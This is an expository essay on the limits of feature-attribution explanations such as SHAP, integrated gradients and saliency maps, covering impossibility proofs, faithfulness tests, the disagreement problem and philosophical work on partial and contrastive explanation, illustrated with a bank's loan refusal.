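The proof builds one model of each kind, using only the feature in question. Inside the interval, one model rises and the other falls. Outside it, each follows a line whose slope can be chosen freely. The feature's score depends only on this function, by linearity, and equals the output at the current value minus the average output over the baseline, by completeness. Changing the slope outside the interval changes that average, and therefore the score, but does not change the model's behaviour inside the interval. Bilodeau and colleagues can therefore give each model any score, including the same score for both. A reader who sees identical lists has to give the same answer for both models, and it will be wrong for one of them. Interaction scores would not help, because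 these models have no interactions.

The argument covers any question about how the model behaves near the input. Bilodeau and colleagues apply it to two common ones, recourse (whether someone should raise or lower a feature to get a better result) and whether the model reacts to something it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. They trace part of the failure to additive completeness, because scores that must add up to the difference from the baseline depend on how the model behaves far from the applicant. They prove that a plain gradient, which doesn't have to add up to that total, reliably detects whether a model reacts to sufficiently small changes.

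This worst-case result shows that misleading models exist in the class but doesn't show that they are common, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. In a simple family of one-feature models with a randomly chosen coefficient, the sign of the score disagreed with the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and moved features by up to 10% of their range. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, but on images no method clearly beat guessing.

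The theorem also assumes that the reader knows only the scores and the broad class of model. A bank can build its model so that higher card balances never lower the estimated risk. An applicant who is told this can work out which way to move the balances, so the theorem no longer applies to that question. It doesn't apply to linear models either, because their scores show which way to move each factor.

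Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what the question is and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. They give a formula for detecting whether a model reacts to a feature, using n runs at random values:

sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

Here δ is how far the feature may move, ε is the smallest change in output that matters, and L is the steepest slope the model can have. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs detect a reaction at least 92% of the time, and the test never raises a false alarm. Testing ten features together takes roughly 20,000 runs. Many practical questions need far fewer. One run with c set to 0 distinguishes f from g, and one run with two accounts closed would show the applicant whether closing them is enough. But the bank has to run the model, because the applicant doesn't have it.

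### What a list rules out

Günther and colleagues ask how much a list narrows down what the model could be. They start with all the functions a reader considers possible, keep those that match the model's output for a given input, and then narrow these to the ones that also match the explanation of that output. They call the explanation informative if this last step reduces the set's Rademacher complexity, which measures how well its functions can fit random labels.

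By this standard, SHAP is informative about decision trees of limited depth but not about those of unlimited depth. An applicant's scores depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for people who share at least one exact value with the applicant. A deep enough tree can match all of these and still give almost any outputs for everyone else. Günther and colleagues conjecture that only simple models have useful explanations for every input.

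Their standard is demanding. SHAP fails it even for models that add up a separate deep tree for each feature, though each score in those models is exactly that feature's contribution relative to its average. The list is accurate for this applicant, but the reader can learn almost nothing from it about anyone else. This limitation matters more to an auditor than to the applicant. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers disclose more than the list, such as a limit on the model's complexity or a guarantee that the explanation changes only slightly between similar inputs.

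The order of the factors in a list may be partly accidental. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of their importance can be faithful to the model, stable when the developer retrains it, and complete. "Complete" here means that the ranking orders every pair of features, not that the scores add up. If two features carry the same information, training can produce equally good models that rank them in opposite orders. A faithful ranking has to match each model, so it can't be stable. The researchers checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematics. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings.

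They recommend averaging the scores of at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties between interchangeable features. This would keep the bank from ranking income above the debt-to-income ratio when another training run would have reversed the order. But the averaged ranking describes 25 models, and the bank used only one of them to refuse the applicant. The theorem also concerns importance across a whole dataset, so it doesn't show that the scores for a single decision by a fixed model are wrong.

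### Sufficient reasons

Another approach drops the scores and looks for features that settle the decision by themselves. A sufficient reason is a set of features S such that, if they keep their current values x, the decision F(x) stays the same whatever values z the other features take:

F(x on S, z elsewhere) = F(x) for every z

Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, distinguish this from a contrastive reason, a set of features that could reverse the decision if their values changed. They also note that "smallest" can mean either that a set has the fewest features possible or only that none of its features can be dropped.

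Suppose a bank asks salaried applicants to pass an income test and everyone else to pass a savings test. Dana is salaried and would pass both tests, so the bank approves her. "Salaried and passes the income test" is a sufficient reason, and so is "passes both tests", which guarantees approval whether or not she is salaried. Dropping any fact from either reason would make it insufficient. Emil is salaried and passes the income test but would fail the savings test, so only the first reason applies to him.

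These explanations are short because the rule is simple. In the bank's 40-feature model, the refused applicant is 11 points over the limit, so a sufficient reason can leave out only features that together could lower the estimate by no more than 11 points. Suppose the features act separately, and card balances could lower the estimate by up to 9 points, new accounts by up to 6, and the other 38 features by up to 1 each. The shortest sufficient reason then leaves out 11 of those 38 features and lists the other 29 of the model's 40. That is closer to a full list than to the one to three reasons that Molnar recommends.

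When features act separately, finding the smallest sufficient set is fairly easy. A program calculates how far each feature could move the result and leaves out the features with the smallest effects first. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) shows that the number of calls to a solver grows only linearly. For general neural networks, the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-hard. Even checking whether one candidate set is sufficient is NP-complete, so no fast method is known. Under standard assumptions, finding the smallest set takes exponentially many of these checks in the worst case. Refaeli and colleagues prove that the problem becomes just as hard once an additive network includes interactions among groups of some fixed size. They find faster methods for models with few overlapping interactions and for a stricter definition of sufficiency.

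Finding a set from which no feature can be dropped takes less computation than finding the smallest set. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) describes the usual procedure, which removes features one at a time and checks each removal, so the bank would need about forty checks. The resulting set depends on the order of removal and may be much larger than the smallest one.

Probabilistic versions try to shorten the explanation by allowing exceptions. A δ-sufficient reason must preserve the decision with probability at least δ when the other features take random values. If being salaried and passing each test are independent and each have a 50% chance, "passes the income test" gives Dana a 75% chance of approval, so that one fact is enough at δ = 0.75. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) uses a definition that limits both the number of features and the error rate, so a developer could ask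 for at most three features.

But allowing exceptions makes the search harder. "Passes the savings test" also gives Dana a 75% chance. Adding the true fact that she is salaried lowers it to 50%, because the bank will then ignore her savings. A longer list is therefore not always more reliable, and a program can't always stop when no single feature can be removed, because removing several together might still work. Bassan and colleagues report that finding a list from which no feature or group of features can be removed is NP-hard even for decision trees, although it is easy for decision trees when no exceptions are allowed. According to *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025), unless P = NP, no fast algorithm for general classifiers can guarantee a list within a factor of nearly d of the shortest, where d is the number of features. Such a guarantee would be hardly better than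 listing every feature.

Bassan and colleagues have new results that are more encouraging for explaining a model's behaviour over a whole dataset. They prove that a program can efficiently find sets with no unnecessary features, even for neural networks, if it averages over a fixed collection of records. Those sets describe which features matter across applicants in general, but an explanation of one applicant's refusal remains hard to compute.

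### The dispute over Shapley values

Critics and defenders of SHAP disagree about what a score should measure. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues argue in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) that both common ways of filling in unknown features cause problems.

The version that uses correlations depends on how the bank divides its data into rows. Suppose a model multiplies income by savings, each measured relative to its average, and both are 1 for an applicant. If the two are independent, each scores 1/2. If the bank then adds a second copy of income, recorded monthly instead of yearly, the scores still add up to 1, but savings rises to 2/3 and each copy of income gets 1/6. Income's total falls from 1/2 to 1/3 although no prediction has changed.

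The version that ignores correlations runs the model on impossible inputs. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, a third feature is always the product of the first two. Replacing it with a value from another record breaks that relationship, so the scores depend on how the model responds to inputs it was never trained on.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum had already defended the second version in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019). They consider a model that outputs x₁ and ignores x₂, where both features are 0 or 1 and always equal. When both are 1, the output is 1, which is 0.5 above the average. Using the correlation between the features gives each of them 0.25 of that difference, while ignoring it gives x₁ the full 0.5 and x₂ nothing. They argue that the second answer is correct because the inputs cause the output, and setting one input by hand breaks its link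 to the others, as in an experiment. This argument doesn't require knowing what causes what outside the computer.

Their argument is convincing when the goal is to explain what the model computes, but their version allows the impossible inputs that Kumar and colleagues object to. Unlike the first version, it also cannot reveal that a model relies on a stand-in for a sensitive feature the model never receives. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third version, which uses known causal relations among the features and counts indirect effects. Its scores depend on whether those relations are specified correctly.

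Choosing a version doesn't remove the problem with f and g. Kumar and colleagues observe that a Shapley value averages many effects, and the effect of changing one input is only one of them. In a model that multiplies independent features centred on zero, every feature gets an equal share of the output. If two features have values of 1 and 10, the output is 10 and each feature scores 5.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) raise a different objection in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient reason from which no feature can be dropped, and irrelevant otherwise. They show that irrelevant features can have nonzero Shapley values, that relevant features can score 0, and that an irrelevant feature can outrank a relevant one. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that this misranking can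 occur in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables.

The two-test bank shows the first two failures. If approval counts as 1, refusal counts as 0, and all combinations of facts are equally likely, the average output is 1/2, so each approved applicant's scores add up to 1/2.

| Applicant | Salaried | Income test | Savings test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana, passes both tests | 0 | 3/8 | 1/8 |
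| Emil, fails the savings test | 1/4 | 3/8 | −1/8 |

Being salaried is relevant to Dana's approval, but its Shapley value is 0. The savings test is irrelevant to Emil's approval because the bank never uses it for salaried applicants, but its Shapley value is −1/8. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) concludes that Shapley values are "fundamentally flawed" as explanations, and so is any tool that relies on them. Its prediction that such scores will mislead decision makers is an inference from the mathematics.

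Sundararajan and Najmi raised a related objection: in the model x₁ + x₂, two features with the same value can get different scores. Janzing and colleagues replied that the scores explain a departure from the average, so the value further from its own average should get a larger score. By the same reasoning, Emil's −1/8 is correct, because someone who knew only that he had failed the savings test would put his chance of approval at 25% instead of 50%. Dana's 0 is an average of effects that cancel out. Being salaried raises the chance of approval for an applicant known only to pass the income test, and lowers it by the same amount for one known only to pass the savings test.

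This defence shows that the scores are correct as averages, but it does not help a reader who takes −1/8 to mean that savings counted against Emil in the bank's decision. To read the score correctly, they need to know that it reflects what each fact would suggest if others were unknown, which isn't apparent from the table.

Some critics want to keep the Shapley formula but change its inputs. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) redefines v(S) so that a feature scores 0 exactly when it is irrelevant. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) proves that its own scores are 0 for every irrelevant feature and positive for every relevant one. Emil's savings test would then get 0, and Dana's salaried status would get a positive score. To compute a feature's score, a program must first find the contrastive reasons that contain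 the feature and then add up their contributions. The number of these reasons can grow exponentially with the number of features.

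## Tests of attribution methods without human participants

Researchers test attribution methods for faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches what the model computes. If the bank's list gives card balances 7 points but the model barely uses them, nobody can learn from the list why the model refused the applicant, however clearly the bank presents it. A list must therefore be faithful to give people a correct understanding of the model, though a faithful list may still be useless to them.

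Scores can add up and still be wrong, as with Kernel SHAP, yet some researchers measure faithfulness by additive completeness. Sarpong and Commey note that methods designed to have this property pass this test automatically. Comparing the scores with the correct ones would be a better test, but for most trained models nobody knows the correct scores. Most tests instead change the model or the input and check whether the scores fit the result.

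### Randomization tests

If a saliency map reflects what a network has learned, destroying what it has learned should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this on image classifiers in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). First, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. Second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

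When the weights were random, the maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but those from Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM stayed almost the same. Guided Backprop computes gradients but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Guided Backprop and Grad-CAM maps together. The maps from these two methods looked much like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines in a photograph without a trained model. A developer could see a sharp outline of a bird and conclude that the network had recognised it, even though the weights were random.

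In the maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input, the bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had random weights, but the signs of the scores were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were random. Both methods multiply a slope by a pixel's value or its distance from the baseline, so the image shows through even when the slopes are noise. Adebayo and colleagues observe that a viewer usually can't see additive completeness in a map, so it doesn't help here.

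Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, questioned the test itself because its images usually contained a single object. Even an untrained network may respond to that object, so an accurate method can produce similar maps for the trained and untrained networks. They built images from pairs of photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon, in which only one of the two determined the label. The trained network's maps highlighted the espresso, while an untrained network's maps highlighted both. Guided Backprop passed this version as well as plain gradients did, and Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the test may be too weak to distinguish between the methods.

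Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that maps of pure noise get excellent scores because the test gives higher scores to maps that are different. They also found that randomizing one layer can leave a network's outputs largely unchanged if connections bypass that layer, in which case a faithful map should stay largely unchanged too. Hedström et al. (2023), in *Sanity Checks Revisited*, proposed two repairs. One averages out the noise, and the other measures how much more complex the map becomes after full randomization. None of these critics dispute that an explanation should depend on the model. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a systematic review, treats passing the test as necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation. Binder and colleagues' results also make failing the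 test weaker evidence against a method than it first appeared.

### Removal tests

Another way to test a ranking is to remove the highest-scoring features and measure how much worse the model does. But a photograph with thousands of pixels replaced looks unlike anything the network has seen, and the network may fail for that reason alone. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this problem in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their network classified 76.68% of ordinary test images correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant value, accuracy fell to 0.5%. Networks trained from scratch on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the fall came from the unfamiliarity of the images rather than from lost information.

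For each attribution method, ROAR (remove and retrain) replaces the top-ranked pixels in every training and test image with the average colour, trains five new networks on the altered images, and measures their accuracy. If the ranking is good, accuracy should drop sharply. On three image datasets, removing the pixels ranked highest by gradients, integrated gradients or Guided Backprop reduced accuracy less than removing random pixels. SmoothGrad also did no better than random, but two variants, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also found that integrated gradients performed poorly in ROAR despite its additive completeness.

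ROAR measures the accuracy of retrained networks, so these results don't prove that the rankings were wrong about the original network. Suppose the bank's model uses income and ignores the debt-to-income ratio, which carries much the same information. A list that ranks income first is correct. But if the bank removes income and retrains, the new model can use the ratio instead and lose little accuracy, so the correct list would score poorly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem with redundant features and try to detect it by removing different shares of the input.

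ROAR results also depend on the shape of the region removed. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) removed 90% of each image in a set of bird photographs. The retrained network had 62% accuracy when they removed random pixels and 5% when they removed one random rectangle, although neither choice used information about the model. They then blurred the maps from several attribution methods. Blurring can't add information about the model, but it improved the result in 76 of 81 comparisons on ROAR and 78 of 81 on ROAD, a variant designed to correct flaws in removal tests. The effect of shape may explain part of the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which seemed to Hooker and colleagues to remove whole objects.

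Retraining takes a lot of compute, and the most popular removal tests still skip it. Their results depend on what replaces the removed pixels. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, ranked more than 15 attribution methods on one image network and got different rankings with different replacements. They prove that this happens even with linear models. In the model 3x₁ + x₂ with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 5, setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 3 and setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 5, which matches the ranking from gradient times input. Adding noise to x₁ changes the output three times as much as adding the same noise to x₂, which matches the ranking from plain gradients, so each ranking is correct for a different kind of change. None of the replacements they tried both removed the information and kept the images realistic, so they designed a new one that improves the trade-off.

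Three attribution methods have been evaluated with randomization, ROAR and a test by Binder and colleagues that covers parts of an image with a blurred copy. No method did well on all three tests.

| Method | Random weights (Adebayo and colleagues) | ROAR (Hooker and colleagues) | Blurred patches (Binder and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Map changes | Worse than random | Worse than Guided Backprop |
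| Integrated gradients | Signs change, outline remains | Worse than random | Worse than Guided Backprop |
| Guided Backprop | Map barely changes | Worse than random | Best of the three |

All three tests used images, so they are only indirect evidence about a SHAP list of forty facts about a loan applicant.

### The disagreement problem

Developers often run several attribution methods on the same decision and get different answers. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 of them had often encountered such disagreement. Most cared about which features ranked highest, their order and their signs, and usually looked at only the top five to ten. All but one thought the attribution values were not comparable between methods.

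Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients. On a neural network that used seven facts about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings for some defendants. The methods disagreed more on a credit dataset with 20 features. On news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same positions. Longer lists have more possible orders, so some of the added disagreement is expected. On images, agreement depended on the size of the parts. LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely on large regions (a rank correlation of 0.90), while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had almost no correlation on single pixels (0.001).

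Attribution methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. On the defendant data, plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. They should differ, because the first pair measures slopes and the second measures contributions. A developer therefore has to know whether a list shows slopes or contributions before using it.

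Few of the practitioners had a systematic way to choose. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of explanations for the same prediction. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose Kernel SHAP 67% of the time it was an option and gradient times input 7% of the time. Some cited a method's theory or how recent its paper was, and others chose the explanation that matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition is risky in debugging, because a developer may reject an explanation that correctly shows the model relying on something absurd. Krishna and colleagues report that 86% of responses described arbitrary rules of thumb or no way of resolving disagreements, but only 14 people said they met the problem at work and were counted in that figure. Seven of them had personal rules, five had no method, and two used a measure such as faithfulness.

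### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks high-stakes decisions should not depend on such explanations at all. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that an explanation of a black box can't be perfectly faithful, because it would then be equivalent to the model and could replace it. If an explanation is wrong a tenth of the time, a user can't know when to trust it. An explanation may also match the model's predictions but rely on different factors. For example, it could attribute a high predicted risk of rearrest to a person's race when the model used only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

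Rudin's alternative is to use a model simple enough for people to follow. The main example compares such a model with COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict rearrest. COMPAS scores require more than 130 factors, and if people enter each one wrongly 1% of the time, more than half of the forms will contain an error. Rudin reports that a model with three rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, is equally accurate. A complete list of factors for such a model is short, so nobody has to choose between completeness and brevity.

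The argument that explanations must be wrong applies best to methods such as LIME, which build a simpler model to imitate the original. Rudin suggests calling many explanations "summaries of predictions" instead, which suits SHAP scores because they are averages.

People who explain models after training usually defend the practice on grounds of accuracy. Krishna and colleagues note that complex models such as neural networks often predict better than simple ones. Rudin argues that the difference is often insignificant for structured data with meaningful features, such as a bank's records, but accepts that neural networks have a large advantage in computer vision. A more modest defence is that explanations are signals to use alongside other ways of debugging and checking a model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats them this way, though it takes no side in the debate.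 The newsgroup classifier that relied on the word "Posting" supports this view, since a developer could confirm LIME's finding by deleting the word and running the classifier again, though an applicant with a refusal letter can't run such a test.

Rudin's examples are small models, but the company Guide Labs has since tried to build an interpretable language model, Steerling-8B. Its team includes Julius Adebayo, who worked on the randomization tests. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the model. Just before the output, Steerling-8B passes information through a layer made up of labelled concepts, drawn from a library of more than 33,000, and an unlabelled remainder. The contributions of the concepts and the remainder add up exactly to the score of each output word. On standard benchmarks, the model came within about 10% of the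 average of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. But the exact sum covers only the last step, because a transformer still computes the concepts. A full list of the concepts would also be far too long to read.

### Faithfulness benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

No attribution method is clearly best. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) found that the ranking of methods changed with the model, the dataset and the test. One response is to test methods on cases where the right answer is known. *XAI-Units* (2025) does this with a set of small tests, because most existing measures show only whether one method beats another, not whether either is good. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) compares attribution maps with known correct ones. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) uses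 language models that should have learned nothing from particular words or positions, so if an attribution method consistently favors some of them, that suggests the method is biased. These benchmarks can show that a method fails on a simple case, but a method that passes may still fail on a large model.

Removal tests are harder to interpret for language models. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs* (2026) tested attributions for generated biographies and found that removing the important sentences had a limited effect, because the model could write plausible text from memory. Some tests also remove words in proportion to their scores, so a method that scores every word highly and one that scores only a few highly are tested on different amounts of text. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026)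 corrects for this by retaining the same expected amount of text for every method.

Newer methods improve on older ones in these tests. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) presents a method that accounts for how the words a model generates before reaching an answer affect later ones. It outperformed simpler scoring in all 40 comparisons on two question sets, by 11% on average. The gain is relative, so it doesn't show how close the scores are to being correct.

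A test on a language model's internal features gave weaker results. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) scored 116 features, then strengthened or weakened them to measure their effects. SHAP and integrated gradients scores correlated at about 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of the effects and did not correlate significantly with their direction. The weights of a linear classifier predicted direction better, with a correlation of 0.41. The SHAP scores would have given a reader some idea of which features mattered, but not of which way they pushed the output.

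Better measurement won't remove every conflict between tests, because they measure different things. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that any two of three standard criteria can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Two of these criteria are sufficiency, which measures how much of the output remains when the model receives only the named features, and comprehensiveness, which measures how much the output falls when those features are removed.

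A hypothetical applicant has two missed payments, high card balances and several new accounts. Either missed payment adds 4 points to the estimated risk, but both together still add 4. High balances and new accounts add 8 points together and nothing separately, so the total is 12. One explanation names the first missed payment and another names the high balances. The missed payment scores higher on sufficiency because it adds 4 points by itself, while the high balances add none. The high balances score higher on comprehensiveness because removing them lowers the risk by 8 points, while removing one missed payment changes nothing if the other remains.

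Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice of criterion has to be justified by how the explanation will be used. An applicant who wants to know what to change needs the explanation that includes the balances.

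## What philosophy and psychology say about complete explanations

Everyday explanations leave out almost all the causes, and people usually accept them. In the 1980s, the philosophers Peter Railton and David Lewis worked out why a partial explanation can still be good. Both thought that every event has a complete explanation in principle, but that nobody needs all of it. Psychologists have since studied which explanations people prefer and how well they judge their own understanding. Most of these experiments concern illnesses, public policies and household devices, so they are only indirect evidence about lists of attributions.

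### Complete explanations in principle

In *Probability, explanation, and information*, Railton (1981) calls the complete account of an event its ideal explanatory text. It would include all the causes, the mechanisms by which they acted and the laws they followed. Nobody writes such a text, but a statement is explanatory if it reduces someone's uncertainty about what the text contains. "Your new accounts counted against you" therefore qualifies, even though it conveys only one line. According to *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation* (Lloyd and Anderson, 1993), the philosopher Wesley Salmon thought Railton's idea could supply what was missing from theories in which explanation depends entirely on context. The text determines which facts are relevant regardless of who is asking, and context affects only which of them to mention.

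Lewis argues in *Causal Explanation* (1986) that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. He describes a car crash caused by an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an approaching car. Each of these has its own causes, and there are further steps between each one and the crash. There is also no single right way to count the causes. The bald tyre could count as one cause, or its bald inner and outer halves could count as two. The bank has the same difficulty when it chooses whether to record income yearly or monthly.

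Lewis thinks it very unlikely that anyone could know or convey the whole history of an event. The bank can print all forty input features, but the history of the refusal also includes the car repair that the applicant paid for by card and the manager who set the limit at 20%.

Other things being equal, Lewis preferred explanations with more correct information to those with less, and he suggested that understanding an event might just mean having information about its causes. But he also noted that a true explanation can fail by telling people what they already know, answering a question they didn't ask, or giving them more than they can handle. He compared explanation to describing Melbourne's rail and tram network, where a full map may be little help to someone who wants to know which tram to catch.

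An explanation can also be useful because it rules a cause out. In one of Lewis's examples, someone asks why a CIA agent was present when a head of state dropped dead, and the answer is that it was a coincidence. A refused applicant may want to know whether their postcode counted against them. A sentence naming the two largest factors would not answer that, but a full list would if they found the right row and the method gave unused features a score of 0.

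### How people choose among causes

Someone who asks why a fire started will probably hear about the lightning and not the dry leaves, although the fire needed both. Germund Hesslow discussed this in 1988 as the problem of causal selection. David Lewis had earlier declined to offer any theory of how people select causes, and many philosophers assumed that the choice was arbitrary.

Woodward's *What Explains Causal Selection?* reviews experiments in which participants rated how much each of two factors caused an outcome. In one story, a secretary could not take an important message because a staff member and a professor had both taken pens from the desk. Staff were allowed to take pens but professors were not, and participants rated the professor's action as more of a cause. The studies found that people favour the factor that is unusual or breaks a rule when the outcome needs both factors,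 and the more normal one when either would have been enough.

These patterns could help or mislead a refused applicant. Suppose high card balances are common among the bank's applicants and three new accounts are rare. If the model refused the applicant only because of the combination, people would tend to name the new accounts, and closing them would reverse the decision. If either fact was enough for a refusal, people would tend to name the balances. An applicant who then paid off the cards would be refused again because of the accounts. Woodward argues that selecting causes often serves a sensible goal, such as identifying the best factor to change, but accepts that people sometimes select causes that don't serve their goals.

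The choice also depends on what the person asking has in mind. The philosopher Rebecca Schweder argues that the beliefs of the questioner and the explainer supply a reference class, the set of cases they are comparing the event with. Peter Lipton built a theory of explanation on such comparisons. *Contrastive* explanations answer "Why this rather than that?" Lipton's Difference Condition, which *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) adopts, requires the answer to cite a cause of what happened that has no counterpart in the alternative.

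Lewis writes that he went to Melbourne in 1979, rather than to Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington, because Monash University invited him. He also liked places with good friends and plenty of trains, but that would have been a cause of his going to any of the four, so it doesn't explain why he went to Melbourne rather than one of the others.

*Explainable AI* (2017) reports that most researchers in this field, including the psychologist Denis Hilton in 1990, think every why-question asks why one thing happened rather than another, even if nobody states the alternative. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben, who doubted this and argued that traditional theories of explanation could handle contrasts anyway.

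### Three contrasts for one refusal

The refused applicant could have at least three comparisons in mind. Suppose the features act separately and a colleague matches the applicant on 37 of the 40 features, including card balances. The colleague has no new accounts, asked for a smaller loan and has not moved house recently.

| The applicant's question | Comparison | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why is my risk higher than average? | The average applicant, at 12% | All forty scores, which sum to 19 points |
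| Why did you refuse me and approve my colleague? | The colleague, at 19% | New accounts (5 points), a larger loan (4) and a recent move (3) |
| Why did you refuse me now and approve me last year? | The same applicant, at 31% last year too, when the limit was 35% | The bank lowered its limit to 20% |

Card balances have the largest score in the bank's list, but they are not part of the answer to the second question, because the colleague's cards are just as full. With the colleague as the baseline, that answer is short and additively complete. *Explainable AI* attributes the general point to Lipton, who argued that someone can answer a contrastive question completely without knowing all the causes of the event. The answer here is short only because the two people are so similar, and it could need thirty rows if they differed in thirty ways.

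The answer to the third question is not in the list, because the limit is not an input to the model. Someone could therefore read all forty rows carefully and still not learn why the decision changed.

When a model chooses among several categories, an accurate attribution can also fail to answer the question. *Contrastive Explanation* describes an explanation of a bird classifier that points to the beak, feathers, wings and feet. This doesn't help someone who wonders why the model did not label the bird a magpie, because magpies have all of these too. A better answer would mention the magpie's white colouring and larger wingspan.

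### Miller's case for contrastive, selected and social explanations

Tim Miller, a computer scientist, brought this research to the attention of people who build AI systems. Molnar's advice to give one to three reasons is based on Miller's review, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017). Miller concludes that explanations are contrastive, and that people select a few causes, with some bias, and rarely if ever expect a complete list. He also concludes that explanations are social, because the explainer adapts them to what the listener seems to believe, and that citing statistics is less effective than citing causes. For example, telling an applicant that 31% of similar people default would be unsatisfying without saying why they default.

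Miller's conclusions describe how people explain things to one another and may not apply to what helps someone understand a model. Friends lose little by starting with a short explanation because they can ask follow-up questions, which an applicant with a refusal letter often can't do.

Short explanations also rely on what the listener already knows. Lewis discusses the explanation that a beam of light passes through a certain point because that point lies on its quickest path. He argues that this tells people something about the causes only if they already know a good deal about how light travels. Most people know that fires need fuel, so they lose nothing when an explanation of a fire leaves out the dry leaves. But few applicants know how a credit model treats new accounts, so most can't fill in what the bank omits.

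There is some direct evidence that contrasts help. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) reports that explanations comparing the model's choice with the one a person is likely to make by mistake can improve people's own skill at the task. This supports the contrastive and social parts of Miller's case more than the selective part, because the explanations were designed to correct a particular error, not just to be short.

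### Preferences for simple and complex explanations

People often prefer an explanation with fewer causes, even when it is less likely to be true. In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) asked students to diagnose an alien with two symptoms. One disease could cause both symptoms, while two others could each cause one. When students weren't told how common the diseases were, 96% chose the single disease as the most satisfying explanation.

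In a second experiment, 144 students also learned how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. In the most extreme version, 50 aliens had the disease that caused both symptoms, while 610 and 620 had the other two diseases. If the two common diseases are independent, about 504 aliens have both, which makes that combination about ten times as likely as the single disease. Even so, 39% of the students who saw this version chose the single disease. Across all the versions, students behaved as if the simpler explanation started out about four times as likely as the other.

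The preference also seems to have distorted what people remembered. In a third experiment, 108 students saw pictures of test results for individual aliens and later estimated how common each disease was. The single disease affected about 7% of the aliens. In the two versions where it was by far the less likely explanation, students who had chosen it estimated 19% and 29% on average, while those who had chosen two diseases estimated 8% and 10%. Students who chose the single disease overestimated only how common that disease was, which suggests that they did so because they had already settled on it as the explanation.

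More information reduced the preference for simplicity. In the fourth experiment, some students also learned how many aliens had each pair of diseases, and only 17% chose the less likely single disease. In the second experiment, 61% chose it when they had to work out the number themselves. Asking students for the most likely explanation instead of the most satisfying one had a smaller effect, which was not statistically significant. The result suggests that people can accept a more complex explanation when someone states how the factors combine, which a list of separate scores doesn't show.

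Lombrozo's students had to work out which causes were present, whereas the bank already knows all forty facts about the applicant. The students' choices therefore don't show that people want an explanation to leave out causes that were present.

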